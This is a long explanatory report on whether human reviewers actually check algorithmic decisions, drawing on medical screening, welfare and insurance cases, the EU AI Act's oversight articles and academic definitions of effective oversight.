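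Earlier analyses found that the AI-supported system detected 29% more cancers and cut scan-reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Using one reader instead of two for every scan would have cut the work by 50%, so a 44% cut means that roughly nine scans in ten had a single reader.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't necessarily help patients. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, and which include tumours that the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up of the women to count these cancers. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

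This is about 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that some reports described as a 12% reduction but that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported system was not worse, and it did. The vendor's claim of 27% fewer aggressive cancers, relayed by Femtech Insider, is based on even smaller numbers.

Epocrates reports that screening caught a significantly higher share of cancers than the traditional system, which caught 73.8%, and that both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The radiologists achieved this with far less reading.

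Chen's experiment raises the worry that radiologists stop looking wherever a program marks nothing. If they had largely done so here, the cancers the program missed should have turned up between screenings, because most scans no longer had a second reader to catch them. The rate of these interval cancers didn't rise. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers for that reason, but if so, the extra cancers the program found made up for it.

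Software helped in Sweden but not in Agarwal's experiment, probably in part because the Swedish program also determined how much human attention each scan received, so its usefulness didn't depend entirely on how well a radiologist weighed its assessment. The programs and diseases also differed. MASAI tested the sorting and the marking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

MASAI also had no group in which the program read alone. One or two radiologists with the program did better than two without it, but the program might have done as well or better by itself. Vaccaro's results are a reason to take that possibility seriously. They don't settle it, because screening radiologists specialize in a task they perform thousands of times a year, and most participants in laboratory experiments are not specialists.

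### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

A doctor performing a colonoscopy steers a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen, but it can't carry out the examination by itself. Doctors are usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their examinations that find at least one adenoma, and those with higher rates prevent more cancer.

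In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy as part of a trial, with the system switched on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had on average more than 27 years' experience.

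Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. An earlier experiment they cite gives some support for this, since doctors moved their eyes less when they had the software's help. But their own study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall.

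Conditions at the centres changed considerably during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that tiredness or lack of time might have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, which would be easier to reverse.

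The patients after the change were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear drop. They had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which might have helped show whether the drop came from haste or loss of skill. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their rates had been high by chance in the three months before the change. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

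In the same three months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a figure that gets less attention. This was higher than the 22.4% they found without it, but lower than the 28.4% found before it was introduced. One explanation is that the software partly made up for a decline it had caused. Another is that the busier schedule lowered detection every day and the software helped a little. It isn't possible to tell from the study which is right. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if the first is true, trials that alternate days with and without software may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse.

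A trial in Norway tested this more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate.

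| Doctors | What they found | Before the software | With it | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(In Poland the last two columns come from the same months, since the software was on only some of the time.)

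The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The Norwegian trial is also small, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. A fall in odds as large as the central Polish estimate of 31% therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

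The two trials may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors knew that the software would be back within days, while the Norwegians had to manage without it. Doctors who expect the software back might search less carefully without having lost any skill. If so, the Polish result is closer to complacency than to deskilling. Airline pilots in Casner's simulator tests had kept most of their handling skills after years of little practice, which also suggests that three months is a short time to lose a skill.

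Beginners face a different risk, since they may never acquire the skill. The little evidence so far is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better-quality examinations than doctors who had trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

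### Scans without a doctor, and doctors without scans

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "we should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. He was roughly right about performance on some tasks. The 2019 program in Agarwal's experiment outperformed most of the participating radiologists.

Hospitals have been slower to let software work alone. Agarwal and colleagues report that by 2020, 55 companies were selling 119 AI products for radiology, most of them designed to support a doctor. One exception in medical imaging is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Another is ChestLink, for which the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in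 2022. It reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the others to a radiologist. This division of labour is close to the one Agarwal and colleagues calculated, except that their radiologists would not see the program's assessment of the difficult scans.

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists has turned out to be wrong. Lund University says breast radiologists are in short supply, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. If hospitals had followed his advice, the shortage would be worse, because a new radiologist takes years to train.

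Better software won't necessarily reduce the number of radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues note that a program can replace a doctor on particular cases and still make the doctor more valuable overall, because the job includes many different tasks. A screening service that cuts its reading by 44% could employ fewer radiologists, but while it is short of staff, it is more likely to use the saved time to shorten its waiting lists. That could change if the shortage ends.

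The work that remains could also become harder to learn. If software takes the plainly normal scans, trainees, who need to know what normal looks like, will see fewer of them. In Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners. The experienced readers had probably gained most of their experience by reading mammograms without any suggestions.

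## Caseworkers who review algorithmic decisions about people

A caseworker who doubts a prediction about a stranger's behavior has nothing as definite to check as a radiologist's scan, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet and may never happen. Public agencies use such predictions to decide who gets job training or police protection, and insurers use simpler software to decide which medical bills to pay. A staff member usually has to approve the result. It is easy to count how often staff disagree with the software, but much harder to find out whether they disagreed in the right cases.

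### Polish job centres

In 2014 the Polish government began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. Software calculated the profile from 24 items. Eight, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview. About a third of people were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

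Counsellors could change the computed profile, and about half did so at least once. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of all profiles. If, for illustration, the software was wrong about one person in ten, counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of its errors, even if every change was an improvement.

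Changing a profile took more work than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason for the low figure, followed by fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. In December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each item the counsellor had to fill in. The ministry also refused to disclose the scoring rules until a court ruled against it in 2016, so a counsellor who thought a profile was wrong probably couldn't work out which answer had caused it.

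The government had also given the counsellors conflicting aims. It wanted them to have the final say, but it had introduced the software to make decisions more uniform across almost 350 job centres, and every override reduced that uniformity.

The 0.58% understates counsellors' influence, because they could affect the answers that went into the calculation. The ministry advised them not to show people the list of possible answers, so counsellors decided how to word each question and which option was closest to the reply. When a homeless person explained what made it hard to find work, none of the 22 options fitted. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the lack of an address seemed to be the only problem. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score would otherwise have been.

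A later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), describes such practices as working around the system without openly correcting it. These workarounds may have helped some people and harmed others, but nobody could review them because the record showed only a computed profile that the counsellor had accepted. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, holding that parliament should have decided which data it used, and the government moved to abolish it by December 2019.

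### Domestic violence ratings in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to judge which women are most likely to suffer further abuse. An officer asks a woman who has reported violence a series of questions and enters her answers. The software then rates her risk on a scale that runs up to "extreme", and the rating guides her protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers check on her discreetly from time to time at the lowest levels and give her an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the rating if they see a greater danger, but a 2014 study found that they kept the software's rating in 95% of cases. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reported that officials were still giving a figure of about 95%.

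Officers probably accepted some ratings they should have changed. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of the women rated "negligible" and 14% of those rated "low" reported further harm. Of 98 women whose killings came under judicial review, 55 had one of those two ratings. The 95% acceptance rate alone doesn't show poor oversight, because perfect reviewers would also accept 95% of ratings if the software were right that often.

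These figures show that many of the women in danger had ratings that gave an officer little reason to worry. They don't give an error rate, because violence can still occur when the risk is correctly rated as low. The police also protect women with higher ratings more closely, which may prevent some of the violence that the software predicted.

The reason officers accept so many ratings is less clear than in Poland. They have usually sat with the woman and may have noticed things the questionnaire doesn't cover, so their difficulty is more likely to be knowing how to use this evidence than lacking it. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that the system gives more weight to factors that research has linked to repeat violence, but he declined to disclose the exact formula. An officer who doesn't know the formula can't tell whether the rating already accounts for a particular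 threat or should be raised because of it. Agarwal's radiologists had a similar problem with the chest X-ray program. Raising a rating also commits the police to more work.

The women themselves might notice a mistake if they knew their ratings. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, found that only 35% of the women interviewed knew theirs. The Interior Ministry objected that the audit rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments since 2007, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The objection to the percentage is fair, but the ministry had turned down Eticas's offers of a free internal audit. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the system, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

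### A second per claim at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. These figures come from internal documents that ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, examined with The Capitol Forum. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those months, which at the average pace would have taken about 40 hours.

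The system, called PXDX, checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the test or procedure acceptable. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for rejection and a doctor signs the denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening the patient's file. One described clicking through 50 claims in ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases each had cleared.

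Polish counsellors lacked time for reviews that the ministry expected them to do. Cigna's savings depended on fast reviews, because a proper review would have removed much of the financial reason for rejecting the claims. Former executives said that an ordinary rejection, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the list cost no more than that, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay for them. Alan Muney, who led the team behind the system, said that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors.

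Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. It declined to answer further questions. The Hospitalist reported that plaintiffs in California later sued the company over the system.

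Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. One who did was a doctor. Cigna had refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, although the test confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer looked at his medical record and found the test justified. The original letter carried the name of a Cigna medical director, so she was the person most likely to appear responsible for the mistake. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone only partly fits such a doctor, because she could have opened the patient's file.

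### Michigan leaves out the reviewer

Michigan's system for processing unemployment claims, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to cases the computer had decided. The state charged many people tens of thousands of dollars, because its penalties were four times the disputed sum, and collected the money from their wages and tax refunds. Government Technology reported that 20,000 or more people were falsely accused.

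The 93% figure doesn't describe every case. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers a later review of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed so far in 2017, which is still far too many for accusations of fraud.

At 7% accuracy, even a poor reviewer can improve the results. Review raises accuracy if the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects is more than about 0.075 times the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns. Deciding each accusation by coin toss would have raised accuracy from 7% to about 50%.

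In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the system run without human intervention but kept using it, with a person verifying each fraud finding. Nobody had checked the earlier cases before the penalties went out. The state's own staff found the errors when they later reviewed those cases, which suggests that earlier review could have caught them. However, a reviewer who signed as quickly as Cigna's doctors would have approved the same accusations.

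### The hotline in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who corrected a faulty risk score. The staff work on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. Software calculates the score from public records by estimating the chances that the county will remove a child from the home and that someone will call about the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

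Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had returned zeros for some of the information about families, which made some scores wrong. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but a few were far off. The fault created an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up with real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 11,802 referrals to work out what each score should have been and compare it with what staff had seen and done.

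| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | No label | 57% |

The first two rows differ, which shows that staff did not simply follow the score on the screen. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was right or more than 12 points too low. Caution alone does not explain their decisions. Among the investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

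The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff closed 43% of the calls that carried the label by mistake, but also 34% of all calls that carried it. Among calls with lower scores, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones. They were therefore better at recognizing when a score was too low than when it was too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged whether a displayed score was wrong by comparing it with the one the software should have produced, which may itself have been wrong about the family. The later decisions to open a case are a partial check on this, because social workers made them after visiting.

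Staff had been paying attention to the tool. Before its launch they investigated 58% of the calls that would have had the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they still had the call and the county's records, which correctly showed the information that the software had read as zero. They had time to look at those records, and they knew how to interpret the original information because they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score.

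The hotline staff could do all this without knowing that the software had a fault, and apparently they didn't know. They compensated for its deficiencies by studying the families, whereas Kasparov's shepherd does so by studying the machine. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs behind each score, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped consulting the records.

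*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. That may be sensible, since it was the middling predictions that did harm in Agarwal's X-ray experiment. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the software put too much emphasis on a family's past and on particular risk factors. Eiermann and colleagues call this rationalising. The criticism may be correct, but caseworkers who raise it only when they disagree with a score aren't using it to find errors.

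### Bias that one case can't reveal

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI's tendency to discriminate. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, some received them from an AI designed to be fair, and some decided on their own. The researchers also held interviews and workshops with participants and fairness experts.

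The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the centre that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may perpetuate discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that the overseers' own preferences influenced decisions as much with an AI as without one. In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. If people accept advice only when it suits them, they will override fair and unfair recommendations alike, and some of their overrides will restore a bias that the fair system's designers had removed.

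Even an unprejudiced overseer would have struggled to detect the discrimination. Suppose a system recommends 60 of every 100 qualified men and 45 of every 100 equally qualified women. It turns down 55 of the women, but it would have turned down 40 of them if they had been men. A manager looking at one rejected woman can't tell whether she is one of the 40 or one of the other 15. The discrimination shows up only when somebody compares the results for many applicants, so a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't detect it, however much time and training they have.

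This is one argument for checking the system as well as each decision. Green (2021) would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works.

### What makes a reviewer a check

Expertise and separate evidence aren't enough to make review effective. Cigna's reviewers were doctors, and Polish counsellors spoke to every person they classified but still changed almost nothing openly. Both groups lacked time, and the Polish counsellors had to give reasons only when they disagreed. Disagreeing could also be inconvenient in Allegheny County, where staff needed approval to close each "mandatory" call, but they still closed a third of them. Taking a doubtful case to a supervisor may be easier than leaving a justification on file for a ministry, since the supervisor shares the responsibility.

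Those comparisons cross countries and kinds of work, and nobody has varied the conditions one at a time. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on Polish staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, so better training or a better screen is unlikely to be enough by itself. The most plausible reading is that reviewers act as a check when they can reach a decision from evidence other than the score, have time to do so, and aren't penalised for acting on it. If any of these conditions is missing, approval is the easiest course, and an outsider can learn almost nothing from it about whether the decision was right.

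An agency can't tell from the number of overrides whether caseworkers catch the software's errors, because a low number may mean that the software is good or that reviewers aren't checking it. It could instead give staff closed cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and see whether their decisions follow the errors. Because the cases are closed, this would repeat Allegheny's accident without putting a child at risk.

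A simpler question is whether reviewers could do the job without the score. Hotline staff in Allegheny County regularly had to, because the software had too little information to show a score for 7.5% of referrals. Bainbridge wanted plant operators to get similar practice by taking some hands-on control in every shift. But De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired after the tool arrived would correct its errors as well as existing staff did, and the unscored referrals may not give new staff enough practice to learn the job.

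## The legal duty of human oversight

Cigna's doctors would have satisfied a rule that only required a human reviewer. Under the European Union's stricter AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, people must be able to oversee every high-risk AI system effectively, and the organisation using the system must choose competent overseers.

High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Polish job centres' profiling software would probably have counted as high-risk, because it controlled access to public services. So would most diagnostic software, which EU law regulates as a medical device. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside these rules because they have their own safety laws. The Act only requires the Commission to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new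 rules under those laws.

### What the provider must make possible

Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could have foreseen. Accuracy isn't part of that purpose, so an overseer who wrongly changes a few correct outputs but prevents one serious harm may still serve it.

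The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. Either way, the design must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
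4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

Staying aware of automation bias is a modest requirement, and research has found that instructions don't prevent the bias. A provider might comply by displaying a warning that has no effect. The requirement for a stop button is based on the assumption that a safe state exists, but halting software that decides on benefit payments could leave claimants without money.

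The power to override can make results worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes a classifier that proposes a set of answers with a chosen minimum probability of including the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, people and machine together were more accurate when the person had to stay within the set. The provider of a high-risk system would probably have to let the person choose an answer outside the set.

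Article 14 sets no minimum correction rate and no maximum false override rate. A provider therefore has to work out what "effectively" means or wait for someone else to define it.

### Two people for a face match

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on CCTV with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

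How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two people check. Suppose the software proposes 100 wrong matches and each checker mistakenly confirms 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 wrong matches get past both. But both will tend to struggle with the same lookalikes. If each checker confirms 35% of the wrong matches that are close lookalikes and 5% of the easier ones, and there are 50 of each, about 6 get through. If the second checker just endorses the first one's verdict, 20 get through. Adding a second checker also means losing more correct matches. If each checker confirms 95% of the correct matches, two independent checkers will both confirm only about 90%, which nearly doubles the number lost.

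The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match can do great harm in these areas. Even then, police who use such software on recorded footage may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone based solely on its output.

### What the deployer must do

That limit on the police is in Article 26, which covers deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before introducing such a system at work, and deployers must tell people when a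 system makes or helps make decisions about them. Fines can reach €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

Polish counsellors had the authority to change a profile but had about five minutes per interview. Article 26 doesn't mention time. A court might interpret "necessary support" to include it, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so they decide how many cases each overseer gets.

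Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The patient who challenged Cigna's refusal to pay for his vitamin D test won seven months after the test, when a European deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period might already have deleted the log.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of more than a year, as Euronews (2025) reported. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators wrote that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

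| Type of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses such as hiring, credit and policing (Annex III of the Act) | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Certain systems used by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already on the market at the starting date | Only after a significant change in design |

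The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the first two dates, and *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives the third. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the exemption for existing systems, which benefits early buyers. A company that installs recruitment software in November 2027 and does not change its design may never have to comply, though AI products change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

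The amendment also softened employers' general duty to train staff. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" and now must take measures to support its development. The requirement for competent, trained overseers is unchanged, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

### Guidance and draft standards

Providers so far have only drafts and non-binding advice on what effective oversight looks like in practice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on the requirements themselves is due later. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

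The most important document will probably be a technical standard on human oversight. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the standard has official recognition, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A draft appeared in Germany in August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment on it until 7 October.

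The draft covers several problems that Article 14 leaves out, including how quickly an overseer must react, overload, and what to do when nobody can intervene in real time. It treats continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and later review as separate kinds of oversight. Another clause goes beyond making people aware of automation bias and covers testing for it. For biometric identification, the draft includes mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent, because the value of a second checker depends on that independence.

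### Decisions without a person

European law addressed decisions made without a human before it addressed human oversight. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at Université Grenoble Alpes, advises organisations to look to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for guidance.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome.

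Adding a person to the process can therefore remove a protection, because an applicant loses the Article 22 right to contest the decision if a bank clerk makes it. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole by requiring that the person's involvement be more than token and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

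The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain how it calculated the score and the bank usually couldn't.

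Under the judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on what the person downstream actually does, so an official signature is no longer enough to avoid it. A job centre that changed only 0.58% of computed profiles would have trouble passing this test. But a court would also need to look at how the reviewers work, since they would have little to change if the system were good.

The United Kingdom put a similar idea into statute in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can settle its meaning for particular kinds of case by regulation. The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the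 people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The relaxed rule gives British organisations less reason to add a nominal reviewer.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sarah Sterz of Saarland University and six colleagues tried to define effective oversight, which these laws leave undefined. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold.

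The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or the consequences. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or the organisation routinely ignores their objections. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective choices "pseudo-options".

An overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy, even if that knowledge isn't perfect. A manager who reviews job applicants one at a time, for example, lacks this knowledge because they can't know that the software discriminates against women.

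Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who lacks it because their job, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

The fourth condition is fitting intentions. Even an able, attentive reviewer with full authority will catch few errors if they mainly want to clear the queue. Cigna's monthly scorecards gave its doctors a reason to want that.

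The five abilities in Article 14 mostly concern the first two conditions. Boredom and bad incentives depend more on how the deployer organises the work, which the Act regulates only loosely. Interface designers can help a little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. But designers can't do much about a bonus for speed.

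Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. If they are right, an overseer who lacks power or knowledge is both ineffective and unfairly blamed, which is the position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people sense this connection. Participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, but it doesn't show whether having a meaningful choice improves oversight.

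The definition is less useful for predicting who will improve results. Agarwal's radiologists could enter any estimate they liked, had seen examples of the program's output and had no obvious reason to want a wrong answer, yet on average the program didn't make them more accurate. They may have lacked epistemic access because they didn't know how to weigh its predictions, but if a disappointing result is the only sign of that, someone still has to measure the results.

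### Control without a watcher

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their account doesn't require anyone to watch the system.

They propose two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person, in design or operation, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

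Uber's test car in Tempe failed the first condition. The people behind it had good reason to want it to brake for a pedestrian, but its software didn't account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. This would have been a failure of control even with a perfect safety driver. The second condition points to the engineers and managers who knew about the car's limits, as well as to the driver. A system that meets both conditions could be under human control with nobody in the loop, and approving every output doesn't necessarily give a person any control.

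This account fits remote assistance and automatically sorted X-rays better than one that depends on an attentive individual, but it is harder to turn into a rule. An inspector can check whether a stop button works but would struggle to certify that software responds to moral reasons, especially when its users disagree about what those reasons are.

### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a person to be involved without deciding what purpose that person should serve. The paper distinguishes nine roles. The table describes five of them and adds, for each, one sign that a person isn't fulfilling it.

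| Role | What the person contributes | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catches errors and bias | Planted errors get through |
| Justification | Gives reasons for the decision | The refusal letter contains only a standard code |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | The named person couldn't have changed it |
| Dignity | Treats the affected person as an individual | Nobody reads what that person wrote |
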